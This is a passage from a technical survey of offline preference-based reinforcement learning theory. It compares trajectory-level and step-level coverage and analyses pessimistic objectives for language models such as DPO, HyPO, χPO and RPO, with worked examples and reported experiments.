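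Xu and colleagues prove that the selected responses are then nearly as good as those chosen by any other reward function in the class, provided the data cover that function's selections. On a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, PET raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0 to 39.2 percent. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy on the pessimistic reward using reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The policy moved far from the data and still performed well, although the theorem for best-of-several sampling does not cover it.

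Kang and Oh treat the harder case of many steps and unknown transitions. Their method, APPO, fits a reward model and a transition model by maximum likelihood, then alternates between two updates. The first finds value functions that give the current policy a low value relative to the data, with a penalty if the rewards they imply differ from the fitted ones. The second shifts the policy toward actions with higher values. The penalty is the average absolute difference between the implied and fitted reward gaps for pairs of recorded trajectories, so it needs no further labels. The proof works because the comparator's error can't exceed the penalty if the penalty's weight exceeds the comparator's largest trajectory density ratio.

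Kang and Oh's theorem for APPO assumes realizable rewards and transitions, a class that contains the value function of every policy under every candidate reward, and a finite trajectory density ratio for the optimal policy. The learner must also choose a weight above that ratio without being able to measure it. When both bounds use the largest density ratio, APPO's requirement for labeled data grows with the square of the ratio, while FREEHAND-transition's grows linearly. A ratio of 100 therefore contributes a factor of 10,000 to APPO's requirement and 100 to FREEHAND-transition's, although Kang and Oh describe the two requirements as matching.

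APPO also needs more unlabeled trajectories than FREEHAND-transition. The number grows as 1/ε⁴ rather than 1/ε², so halving the permitted loss ε takes 16 times as many trajectories instead of four. This may be worthwhile where trajectories are much easier to collect than human judgments. Fitting the value functions is still a non-convex problem. Gradient methods handle it in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that they find the minimum.

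Kang and Oh compared a simplified version of APPO with a standard offline method that used the same type of reward model. They tested both on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with labels computed from the true reward. With 500 comparisons, APPO succeeded 54 percent of the time at pressing a button from above, against 10 percent for the standard method. When a wall stood in the way, the figures were 64 percent and less than 1 percent. The standard method did better on a sweeping task, succeeding 87 percent of the time against 27 percent for APPO. Over all tasks and both dataset sizes, APPO's average rank among five methods was 2.1 and the standard method's was 2.3.

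## Comparing whole trajectories or single steps

APPO's guarantee requires a finite trajectory density ratio for the optimal policy, which is a demanding condition when trajectories are long. Trajectory concentrability is the largest value of this ratio:

C_traj(π) = max over trajectories τ of d^π(τ)/d^ref(τ),

where d^π(τ) is the probability of τ under the comparator and d^ref(τ) is its probability in the data. Step-level concentrability, also called state-action concentrability, compares single steps. If d_h^π(s, a) is the probability that π reaches state s at step h and takes action a there, then

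C_step(π) = max over h, s and a of d_h^π(s, a)/d_h^ref(s, a).

C_step never exceeds C_traj, because the probability of a state and action is a sum over all the trajectories that pass through them. C_step can also be far smaller. Suppose each step has only one state, and the data policy takes the comparator's action there with probability 1/C, independently of the other steps. Then C_step is C and C_traj is C^H. With C = 2 and H = 20, half of the recorded trajectories contain the comparator's action at any given step, but only about one in a million contains it at all 20 steps. Zhan and colleagues state this exponential gap as a proposition, although the trajectory ratio is infinite rather than C^H in the example they use to prove it.

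Step-level coverage is usually enough when the learner sees the reward of every step, as in standard offline reinforcement learning. A comparison of two whole trajectories gives information only about their total rewards, so it is less clear that the learner can tell which steps produced them.

### Two reward functions that no comparison can separate

Zhan and colleagues prove that step-level coverage is not enough in general. Their example has two steps, one state and two actions, X and Y. Half of the recorded trajectories are X then Y, and the other half are Y then X. One candidate reward function gives 1 for X and 0 for Y at each step, and the other does the reverse.

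| Trajectory | Share of data | Total if X earns 1 | Total if Y earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y, X | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| X, X | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Y, Y | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every recorded trajectory has a total of 1 under both functions, so every comparison is a fair coin flip and no amount of data can distinguish the two functions. A policy's expected numbers of X's and Y's add up to 2, and so do its expected rewards under the two functions. Since the best policy for each function earns 2, a policy's losses under the two functions also add up to 2. At least one loss is therefore 1 or more, which is half of what the best policy earns. Yet each action appears half the time at each step, so C_step is only 2 for both optimal policies, while C_traj is infinite because neither X, X nor Y, Y is in the data.

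The theorem holds for every C above 1 and every horizon of at least 2. For horizons longer than 2, the proof adds earlier steps with zero reward. For C between 1 and 2, it confines the problem to a fraction C − 1 of the starting states, and the unavoidable loss is then of order C − 1.

When the reward can be any function of the whole trajectory, such as a bonus for one exact sequence of actions, the lower bound of order √(C/n) from the example of the safe and risky responses still holds, with C_traj in place of C. FREEHAND matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. From the bound and the two-step example, Zhan and colleagues conclude that learning from feedback on whole trajectories is intrinsically harder than learning from feedback on individual steps.

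### When one Markov policy generates the data

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their result assumes that the total reward is a sum of step rewards and that the data came from a Markov policy, which chooses each action based only on the current state.

Let f(s, a) be the error of a fitted reward function at one step, and let f(τ) be the sum of these errors along a trajectory. For a Markov data policy and a Markov comparator, the change-of-trajectory-measure lemma states that

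E_π[f(τ)²] ≤ c H³ C_step(π) E_ref[f(τ)²].

A learner that predicts totals well on the data therefore also predicts them well under the comparator, though the guarantee weakens polynomially in H. The proof uses the fact that, given any state the data policy visits, the error accumulated before it and the error still to come are independent, so they cannot reliably cancel. If the total error is usually small, both parts must be nearly constant in most visited states. States where this fails are rare in the data, so they are also rare under the comparator, up to a factor of C_step.

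The constant c in the proof is 7,425, which matters for short trajectories. With C_step = 2, the lemma improves on the factor C^H only from 29 steps onward. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, found a shorter proof and a much smaller factor:

(E_π[f(τ)])² ≤ (1 + Σ_h χ²_h) E_ref[f(τ)²],

where χ²_h is the chi-squared divergence between the comparator's and the data policy's distributions of states and actions at step h. The factor is at most H times C_step. In the 20-step example each χ²_h is 1, so the factor is 21 instead of about a million. This version bounds the average error rather than the average squared error, but suboptimality depends only on the average.

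The proof rewrites the total error as a sum of surprises. Let f̄(s) be the error that the data policy is expected to accumulate from state s onward. Then

f(τ) = f̄(s₁) + Σ_h [ f(s_h, a_h) + f̄(s_{h+1}) − f̄(s_h) ],

with f̄ equal to zero after the last step. Under a Markov data policy, each bracket averages zero given everything that happened up to state s_h. The cross terms vanish when the sum is squared, so the mean squared total is the mean of f̄(s₁)² plus the mean squares of the brackets. Large errors at single steps then always show up in the total. Moving from the data policy to the comparator costs a factor of χ²_h for the square of each bracket's average, and Cauchy–Schwarz combines the steps.

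The same decomposition improves the guarantee for FREEHAND without changing the algorithm. Suppose π_ref is Markov, generates both trajectories in each pair independently, and serves as the baseline. If rewards are sums over steps, the squared reward-class coefficient is then at most half the sum of the χ²_h. This extends the one-step bound of χ²/2. In the 20-step example, the bound is 10.

### Why both results hold

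The data in the two-step counterexample could not have come from a single Markov policy. With only one state, a Markov policy's second action cannot depend on its first. If the policy picks X half the time at each step, a quarter of its trajectories are X, X. Their total reward is 2 under one function and 0 under the other, so comparisons quickly identify the true function.

The recorded actions are instead perfectly correlated. Let f be the difference between the two functions, which is +1 for X and −1 for Y. The two brackets in the decomposition are then +1 and −1 in some order, so their cross term cancels the sum of their squares.

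Weaker correlation causes the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose 1 percent of the trajectories are (X, X), 1 percent are (Y, Y), and the rest are split evenly between (X, Y) and (Y, X). C_step is still 2, and the inequality of Yuan and colleagues would allow a factor of 3, but the actual factor for this f is 50. C_traj is 100.

This kind of correlation can arise when developers pool data from several sources. If one person always does X then Y and another always does Y then X, each follows a Markov policy, but their mixture is not Markov. Adding the first action to the state would make the mixture Markov. But no record contains X after X, so C_step would become infinite and the lemma would give no bound.

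This explanation fits the papers' own descriptions of their results. Zhan and colleagues write that step-level coverage cannot be enough without additional assumptions, such as assumptions about the reward. The rewards in their counterexample are already sums over steps, so the additional assumption that resolves it concerns the data. Yuan and colleagues also identify the Markov property as the key to avoiding the need for trajectory-level coverage.

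The gain disappears for a language model that writes one token at a time. Its state is all the text so far, so every data policy is Markov, but the last state and action together contain the whole response. C_step therefore essentially equals C_traj, as Jia and colleagues point out. Guarantees for feedback on every token would depend on the same coefficient, so the problem isn't specific to whole-response labels. The lemma helps most where a compact state summarizes the past, as a robot's position and speed may.

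### The price of one label per trajectory

Jia and colleagues use the lemma to learn step rewards from labels that give only each trajectory's total reward. Their learner fits step rewards whose sums match the labels, uses them to fill in the missing rewards, and then runs any standard offline algorithm on the completed data. With a fixed fitted reward, this method requires coverage of all policies, but they show that a pessimistic version requires coverage only of the optimal policy. They conclude that learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the horizon H.

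In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) worked out how large those factors are. In their setting, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and each trajectory has one noisy label between 0 and H whose average is the total reward. Their algorithm, OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic), alternates between pessimistic value estimates and policy updates, as APPO does. APPO fits its reward model once, while OPAC chooses a new reward function in every round, together with a value function. These two functions must fit the labels and be consistent with each other from one step to the next.

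The final policy picks one of the rounds at random and follows that round's policy for the whole trajectory. OPAC needs a class of value functions that can represent every policy's values, but it doesn't need known transitions or a transition model. The class must also be closed under one-step updates for every candidate reward. This condition, called Bellman completeness, is stronger than realizability, and enlarging the class can break it.

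If these conditions hold exactly and the algorithm runs for at least n rounds, its loss relative to the optimal policy is at most of order

H² √(C_step/n),

up to logarithmic factors. A loss of at most ε therefore takes about H⁴C_step/ε² trajectories. With 20 steps, C_step = 2 and a permitted loss of 1 (5 percent of the largest possible total), that is 320,000 trajectories times an unspecified constant.

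Ren and Xie also prove that some problems require at least order H⁴/ε² trajectories. Their hard problems are chains with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions. A rough calculation gives the same rate. A label between 0 and H can have noise of order H, so detecting a reward gap of x at one step takes about H²/x² trajectories. If the learner cannot detect the gap at any of the H steps, its loss is of order Hx. Setting Hx = ε gives H⁴/ε².

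For learners that see every step's reward, the corresponding lower bound is H³/ε², so Ren and Xie conclude that having only a single label per trajectory raises the bound by a factor of H. This factor compares the hardest problems for each kind of feedback. On the chain itself the increase is larger, since the same calculation with noise of order 1 at each step gives only H²/ε². The increase also depends on how noisy the labels are. If the label were the sum of H independent step rewards, its noise would be of order √H, and the calculation would give H³/ε².

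The upper and lower bounds match less closely than their powers of H suggest. The upper bound, as stated, omits the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. If either action could be the better one at each step, there are at least 2^H candidates, and this logarithm grows in proportion to H. The lower bound applies only to cases where C_step is at most 2, so it does not by itself establish how the loss must depend on coverage.

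### Preferences over long trajectories

To learn from comparisons, OPAC only needs to replace the squared error on the labels with the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The leading term of Ren and Xie's bound is still H²√(C_step/n), but with an extra factor of √(1 + 1/α), where α measures how well preferences distinguish rewards when totals range from 0 to H. They treat the preference model as fixed, but this range widens as the horizon grows.

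Zhan and colleagues warn that their link constant κ grows exponentially with the horizon when rewards accumulate at every step. For H = 20, κ is about 485 million, and any other constant based on the sigmoid's smallest slope worsens in the same way. Jia and colleagues' bound for comparisons contains the factor e^(2V), where V is an upper limit on the total reward. They regard the exponential dependence as a property of the Bradley-Terry model, not an artifact of their analysis.

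The exponential factor describes the worst case, and typical comparisons can be much more informative. Suppose each trajectory has 20 steps that each earn 0 or 1 with equal probability. The difference between two trajectories' total rewards has a standard deviation of about 3, and at a gap of 3 the worse trajectory is still preferred about 5 percent of the time. Comparisons become nearly certain mainly when the data mix very good trajectories with very bad ones.

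The problem also disappears if people judge average reward per step, so that the sigmoid applies to the difference in totals divided by H. No comparison then has a nearly certain outcome, but each gives only about as much information as a numerical label with noise of 2H. The number of comparisons needed is therefore polynomial in H.

### When every step must succeed

Totals are not always sums. A proof with one invalid step is not a proof, and a robot that drops a part at any stage fails the task. Ren and Xie model such tasks with step rewards of 0 or 1 and a total equal to their product. They prove that any offline learner then has an expected loss of at least

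(1/4)(1 − n/2^(H−1))

on some problem with deterministic transitions and C_step of at most 2. Bringing the loss below 1/8 takes at least 2^(H−2) trajectories, or about 262,000 for 20 steps and 268 million for 30.

A combination lock with 20 two-position dials shows why. A random setting opens the lock with probability of about one in a million. If the data contain random settings, nearly every label is 0, and each failure rules out only the combination tried. If the learner could see which dials were right, a single trajectory would be enough to find the combination. The change-of-measure lemma doesn't help because the trajectory's total reward is not a sum of step rewards.

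Ren and Xie identify a class of non-additive totals that remain learnable. A version of OPAC needs only polynomially many trajectories if two coefficients are bounded. The first measures how much information about step rewards the total loses, and the second measures how much the value updates lose. For the lock with random settings, the first coefficient is H·2^(H−1), or about 10 million for 20 dials, so the bound correctly gives no useful guarantee. The first coefficient can also be infinite for ordinary sums, because adding a constant to every reward at one step and subtracting it at another changes the step rewards but no total. Such shifts do not affect which policy is best, but because of them the general theorem does not always recover the guarantee for sums.

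### Comparing single actions by their long-run value

People can also compare two actions in the same state. Zhu et al. and Zhan et al. study a model in which labelers judge an action by Q*(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The labelers prefer a to a′ with probability sigmoid(Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, a′)). These comparisons identify the advantage A*(s, a), which is Q*(s, a) minus the largest Q* in that state, so it is zero for the best action and negative for the others.

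Comparing single actions can avoid comparisons whose outcomes are nearly certain. In a task with 20 steps and total rewards up to 20, one wrong action may reduce the total only slightly if later actions can make up for it. If no single action reduces the total by more than 1, the constant that replaces κ is 5.1 instead of 485 million.

Pessimism is harder to apply, however, because a lower bound on Q* is not a lower bound on what the learned policy will earn. Suppose going left at the first step leads to a state whose only action earns 0.8, while going right leads to a state with two actions, worth 1 and 0, that nobody has compared. Labelers correctly prefer right, since optimal play earns 1 there. With enough comparisons, the learner can be confident that right has the higher Q*, so it goes right and then has to guess between the two actions, earning 0.5 on average instead of the 0.8 it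 would have earned by going left.

A valid lower bound must account for the learner's later mistakes. The value of a policy equals the optimal value plus the expected sum of A* along the policy's trajectories. If the learner minimized this sum over all plausible advantage functions, it would go left in the example. But this calculation requires the transition probabilities, which the learner can't estimate from records of a state, two actions and a label because they contain no next state. Even with known transitions and a linear Q*, the maximum inside A* makes finding the worst case a difficult non-convex problem with no simple ellipsoid formula. According to Zhan and colleagues, the guarantee that Zhu and colleagues obtained for action comparisons requires data that cover the entire state space.

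Zhan and colleagues do not use pessimism, and they weaken the coverage condition in another way. Their algorithm, FREEHAND-action, fits an advantage function for each step by maximum likelihood and then acts greedily. Its guarantee assumes a soft margin, meaning that inferior actions are rarely almost as good as the best one in the states that the optimal policy visits. For every action and step, the probability that the action is worse than the best one by less than x must be at most (x/x₀)^β, for some positive x₀ and β. A larger β means fewer near-ties, and β = ∞ means that every inferior action is worse by at least x₀.

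A greedy learner can choose wrongly in a state only if the gap is small or the estimation error is large. The margin limits the probability of a small gap, and the accuracy of the MLE limits the probability of a large error. Balancing the two shows that the loss relative to the optimal policy is at most of order

H |𝒜| ( κ_A² C_act log(H𝒩/δ) / (x₀² n) )^(β/(β+2)).

Here |𝒜| is the number of actions, κ_A is the link constant for advantages, 𝒩 is the bracketing number of the advantage class, n is the number of comparisons per step, and C_act is the coverage coefficient. (The printed theorem has an additional factor that goes to zero as β grows. That cannot be right, because a greedy learner can make mistakes with any finite sample. Adding the two probabilities gives a factor that approaches 1 instead.)

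Halving the loss takes eight times as many comparisons when β = 1, four times as many when β = 2, and twice as many when β = ∞. The familiar 1/√n rate corresponds to β = 2, so the guarantee is weaker than usual when close calls are common.

C_act is finite if the data cover the states that the optimal policy visits and, in each of those states, compare its action with every alternative. States that the optimal policy never visits don't matter, because the learner reaches them only after a mistake, and the bound already counts each mistake as if it could lose the entire reward. Developers can often arrange for labelers to see every action but may have less control over which states appear. If the optimal policy is poorly covered, the theorem does not offer a guarantee relative to a weaker policy instead. In the left–right example, the data lack a comparison needed to cover the optimal policy,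 so C_act can be infinite, and there is no guarantee that the learner will do as well as going left.

The model also makes the strong assumption that labelers know how the task would go under optimal play. They might instead judge an action by what would happen if they took over afterwards. In the left–right example, a labeler who would guess the next action after going right values right at 0.5 and prefers left. A greedy learner would then go left and miss the best total of 1.

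Jia and colleagues show that a learner can use such judgments and still find the optimal policy if it treats the labeler's advantages as step rewards and maximizes their sum over the whole trajectory. Going right loses 0.3 relative to the labeler's own choice, but then picking the better action gains 0.5 over guessing, for a net gain of 0.2. Summing the labeler's Q-values instead gives the wrong answer because it counts later rewards more than once: left scores 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, while right followed by the better action scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Jia and colleagues construct a problem in which this mistake loses at least 1/3 in reward. Their guarantee for advantages assumes known transitions and requires accurate estimates on data that cover every policy.

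## Pessimistic objectives for language models

FREEHAND's search over plausible reward functions is impractical for a language model, so theorists have looked for pessimistic methods that change only the training loss or how the model samples responses. These methods treat each whole response as one action. Most start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

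### Direct preference optimization

Developers who use a reward model usually maximize its average score minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

E_π[r] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π/π_ref)].

A larger η means a weaker penalty. For a given reward r, the best policy has a closed form,

π_r(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(η r(s, a)) / Z_r(s),

where Z_r(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

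r(s, a) = (1/η) log( π_r(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) + (1/η) log Z_r(s).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry model. Substituting this expression into the likelihood gives the DPO objective, which is the sum over comparisons of

log sigmoid( (1/η) log[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − (1/η) log[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)] ).

The quantity (1/η) log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward, and DPO is maximum likelihood estimation over implicit rewards. If the policy class consists of the policies π_r for all r in some reward class, DPO returns the same policy as fitting a reward from that class by maximum likelihood and then maximizing it with the KL penalty. The derivation adds no pessimism, so the KL penalty is the only protection against overestimated rewards.

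### Why the KL penalty is too weak

The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio between the policy and π_ref, so it can stay small when the ratio is very large. Suppose a policy moves probability 0.1 to a response that π_ref gives once in a million times, and otherwise copies π_ref. Its KL divergence is 0.1 × log(100,000) + 0.9 × log(0.9), or about 1.06. Its average density ratio, which determines how much reward errors can grow between the data and the policy, is 0.1 × 100,000 + 0.9 × 0.9, or about 10,000.

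As in the four-action example, an error on a rare response barely affects the average error. If the reward model overrates the one-in-a-million response by 1 and scores every other response correctly, its mean squared error under π_ref is only 0.000001. At η = 20, which corresponds to a common setting for DPO, the closed form multiplies the response's relative probability by e²⁰, or 485 million. If all the true rewards are equal, the policy then gives this response 99.8 percent of the time.

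Another weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's. Shrinking both by the same factor and moving the freed probability to responses that nobody compared leaves the loss unchanged. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single comparison in which response a beats response b. The loss is smallest when b has probability zero, whatever positive probability a has, so a policy that splits its probability evenly between a and a third, worse response also minimizes the loss.

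Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalize this weakness in *The Importance of Online Data*. They prove that whenever π_ref leaves some response uncovered, a policy can fit the rewards on the data with small error and still have a KL-penalized value of minus infinity. For example, suppose π_ref gives each of two responses half the time and never gives a third. The first two have true reward 0, and a DPO policy assigns each an implicit reward of −0.01. At η = 20, each has probability 0.5 × e^(−0.2) = 0.41 under the DPO policy, which leaves 0.18 for the third response and makes the KL divergence infinite. DPO therefore needs a finite all-policy concentrability coefficient, which they call global coverage. This condition is also sufficient, since the loss is then at most of the order of that coefficient times the root-mean-square error on the data.

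### Coverage within a KL ball

Training with an explicit reward model avoids the infinite divergence because the developer samples responses from the current policy and measures the penalty on them. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the final policy's KL divergence from π_ref is at most 2ηR, since otherwise π_ref would have a higher penalized score. Song and colleagues therefore need to bound the density ratio only for policies within that distance. They call this condition local KL-ball coverage and prove that the loss is at most on the order of this smaller coefficient times the reward model's error.

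The local coefficient is never larger than the global one, but it can be enormous. With R = 1 and η = 20, the ball has radius 40, so it contains the policy that always gives a response with reference probability e^(−40), whose density ratio is above 10¹⁷. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can grow exponentially inside the ball. Global coverage also holds, with an even larger coefficient, because language models usually give every string positive probability. The theorems therefore explain a qualitative difference between the two methods but don't give a useful error bound for either. Song and colleagues also conjecture that the KL penalty cannot give a guarantee that depends only on the comparator's coverage.

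The "online data" in their title are new responses without new labels. New labels would help more. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that, for policies with linear implicit rewards, repeated rounds of DPO on newly labeled responses from the current policy need a number of comparisons that grows like log(1/ε), where ε is the distance from the target policy. In the worst case, an offline learner needs a number that grows like 1/ε².

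Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty measured on unlabeled responses from the current policy. They prove that DPO would have the same guarantee as reward-based training if it excluded every policy outside the KL ball. HyPO approximates that constraint with its KL penalty, whose weight the developer tunes.

They tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 44.4 percent with DPO to 50.5 percent with HyPO, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. For a model half that size, the win rate rose from 42.2 to 46.4 percent. HyPO still won less often than reinforcement learning with a reward model had in earlier work.

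### Changing one function in DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep DPO's simplicity but use a stronger penalty. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), replaces the logarithm in the DPO objective with the link function

φ(z) = z + log z, where z = π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s).

It also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to twice the reward range R, where true rewards lie between 0 and R.

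The new link corresponds to a different divergence. For a penalty of the form E_ref[f(π/π_ref)], the best policy satisfies r = (1/η) f′(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, provided it gives every response a positive probability. Half the chi-squared divergence has f(z) = (z − 1)²/2, so its derivative is z − 1. This penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the formula then fails. Adding the KL divergence keeps every probability positive and adds 1 + log z to the derivative, which gives φ. χPO therefore penalizes a policy by

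(1/η) ( χ²(π)/2 + KL(π‖π_ref) ),

where χ²(π) is the average density ratio minus 1. For the policy that moved probability 0.1 to a one-in-a-million response, the term in parentheses is about 5,000, compared with 1.06 under the KL penalty alone.

The stronger penalty also limits how much a single reward error can change the policy. The ratio π/π_ref for one response can reach e^(ηR) under the KL penalty, but at most 1 + ηR under the mixed penalty. With η = 20 and R = 1, these limits are 485 million and 21. A response with a one-in-a-million probability under π_ref can therefore have a probability of at most 0.000021 under χPO, however wrong its fitted reward is.

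### Why the chi-squared penalty works as pessimism

Let e be the root-mean-square error of χPO's implicit reward gaps on pairs drawn from π_ref. The earlier argument with centred errors shows that the error in any policy's estimated advantage over π_ref is at most √(χ²/2) × e. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's policy π̂ is exactly the best policy for its own implicit reward under the mixed penalty. Combining these facts gives

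J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ √(χ²(π)/2) e + (1/η)( χ²(π)/2 + KL(π‖π_ref) ) + [ √(χ²(π̂)/2) e − χ²(π̂)/(2η) ].

Only the last bracket depends on the learned policy. It has the form xe − x²/η, which is never larger than ηe²/4, so for a policy that moves far from the data, the penalty exceeds any possible gain from overestimated rewards. Under a KL penalty, the bracket would be √(χ²(π̂)/2) e − KL(π̂‖π_ref)/η. With e = 0.02 and η = 20, the reward of the policy with a KL divergence of 1.06 could then be overestimated by up to 1.4, but its penalty would be only 0.05. The mixed penalty would be about 250.

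The remaining terms depend on the comparator, the error and η. A large η makes ηe²/4 large, and a small η makes the penalty on the comparator large. With the best η for a given comparator, Huang and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most of order

V e^(2R) √( C(π) log(|Π|/δ) / n ), where C(π) = E_π[π/π_ref].

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and V bounds the difference between two implicit rewards. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that π_ref generates both responses in each pair, and that the policy class contains the best policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty. When the class comes from reward functions bounded by R, V is at most 2R. The number of comparisons needed then includes a factor of V²e^(4R), which at V = 2R is about 218 for R = 1 and about 49 billion for R = 5. This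 factor grows faster than FREEHAND's sample size, which grows like e^(2R).

The best η depends on the comparator's coverage, as does the best weight in the penalized max-min problem. Setting η proportional to √n works for all comparators at once, but the bound then grows linearly with C(π) rather than with its square root.

In practice, coverage is the more serious limit. By Jensen's inequality, the average ratio is at least e^KL. The trained models in Song and colleagues' experiments had KL divergences between 27 and 69, so their average ratios were above 500 billion. χPO's guarantee relative to such a model is vacuous for any feasible dataset. Some comparators have good coverage. For example, a policy that draws 16 responses from π_ref and returns the one with the highest true reward has an average ratio of about 8 if there are no ties. With this comparator, a million candidate policies,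 R = 1, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.55 times an unspecified constant.

Huang and colleagues also analyze a version with an explicit reward model. They fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, then optimize the policy against it under a smoothed chi-squared penalty. The guarantee does not involve V, but it adds two terms, one for the error in optimizing the policy and one for the limited number of prompts. The second term is easy to reduce by adding more prompts, since they need no labels.

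### A problem that defeats the KL penalty

Huang and colleagues built a problem with four responses and two candidate reward functions. The dataset has n comparisons, and the reference probabilities also depend on n.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

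With probability between 6 and 14 percent, neither the good nor the bad response appears in the data. The two reward functions then fit the data equally well, and maximum likelihood may select the rival. No method could reliably find the good response from such data. But the ordinary response has a density ratio of only 2, so a pessimistic method should do nearly as well as always giving the ordinary response.

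Under the KL penalty, the bad response becomes more probable than the ordinary one once η exceeds 2 log n, which is 13.8 for n = 1,000. The losses below are relative to always giving the ordinary response and come from solving for the best policy under the rival reward.

| η | Loss with KL penalty | Loss with mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.030 | 0.061 |
| 20 | 0.478 | 0.003 |
| 200 | 0.500 | 0.025 |

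The KL penalty does better at η = 7, so a developer could avoid the failure by knowing to choose η near log n. To rule this out, Huang and colleagues add a second, equally common prompt for which the ordinary response is better than the others by only log 2/(2 log n). Any η below 2 log n is too cautious for this prompt. The model gives the ordinary response at most two thirds of the time, and the overall loss is at least log 2/(16 log n). Any larger η loses at least 1/16 because of the first prompt. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only halves the smaller of these losses, while χPO achieves a bound of order 1/√n here, which falls by a factor of about 32.

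The example also applies to training with an explicit reward model, because DPO and reward-based training return the same policy here and all rewards are bounded. It therefore supports Song and colleagues' conjecture when loss is measured as lost true reward. If the goal includes the KL penalty, that penalty can give much stronger guarantees. As in the earlier four-action example, the problem changes with n, so the theorem does not show that DPO keeps failing on a fixed problem as n grows. The loss on the second prompt is also small in absolute terms, about 0.006 for a thousand comparisons.

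The first prompt also reproduces a puzzling feature of DPO training, that the probabilities of both winners and losers fall. At η = 20 the KL-penalized policy gives the ordinary response 4 percent of the time, down from 50 percent under π_ref, because it has shifted probability to a response outside the data. This shift isn't always harmful. Song and colleagues describe a case with linear rewards in which the lost probability goes to a better response that nobody compared.

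### How χPO performed on a summarization task

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the same kind of Reddit summaries, and GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| η | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 20 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 20 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 200 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
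| 200 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the standard η = 20 and one pass, the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears with longer training or a weaker penalty. The theory predicts this because the KL-penalized ratio can grow exponentially in η.

However, the experiment does not test the theorem directly. The density ratios made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues used the more general link z^α + γ log z, added further clipping, and searched over two values each of α and γ. In five of the six settings they used α = 1/4, which gives a weaker penalty than chi-squared. They state that such penalties also have single-policy guarantees, with slower rates, but do not write out the proof.

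### Adding a supervised loss

Liu and colleagues reach a different modification of DPO by starting from the penalized max-min problem. Let ℓ(r) be the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons under r, μ the baseline policy and α the weight on pessimism. Their learner solves

max over π, min over r, of ℓ(r) + α ( E_π[r] − E_μ[r] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref) ).

When the order of the maximum and minimum can be reversed, the learner maximizes over policies first. The solution is π_r, and the maximum of E_π[r] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref) is (1/η) E[log Z_r(s)]. The term multiplied by α is then the average of (1/η) log Z_r(s) − r(s, a) over the baseline's responses. By the same identity that produced DPO, this equals −(1/η) log(π_r(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). Dropping the part that does not depend on the learned policy leaves

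DPO loss + (α/η) E_μ[ −log π(a|s) ].

The second term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline's responses. In the example with a single comparison, where a beat b, choosing a as the baseline response removes the ambiguity, because the supervised loss is smallest when a has probability 1. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO).

The guarantee described earlier for the max-min problem carries over to RPO only if the reversal is valid, which requires the reward class to be nearly convex. The four-response problem shows that this assumption matters. When the data contain neither the good nor the bad response, the two candidate policies give every recorded response the same probability, so the supervised loss can't distinguish them either, and RPO may still return the policy that favors the bad response. Huang and colleagues prove that,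 for every α, RPO has the same lower bounds as the KL penalty on the two-prompt version. The class in this example contains only two reward functions, so it is far from convex. If it also contained their average, which gives the good and bad responses 1/2 each, the adversary could choose that function and remove the incentive to gamble.

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two series of models with about 7 billion parameters, using the winning responses as the baseline. During training, RPO kept the probabilities of the winning responses notably higher than DPO did. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56 percent of the time in one series and 54 percent in the other, but each figure comes from 150 prompts and has a standard error of about 4 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 questions judged by GPT-4, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2 percent with DPO to 23.3 percent with RPO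 in the first series, and from 15.4 to 15.5 percent in the second. These results suggest a small benefit, but it may not come from pessimism, since imitating good answers could help for other reasons.

### Other ways to build in uncertainty

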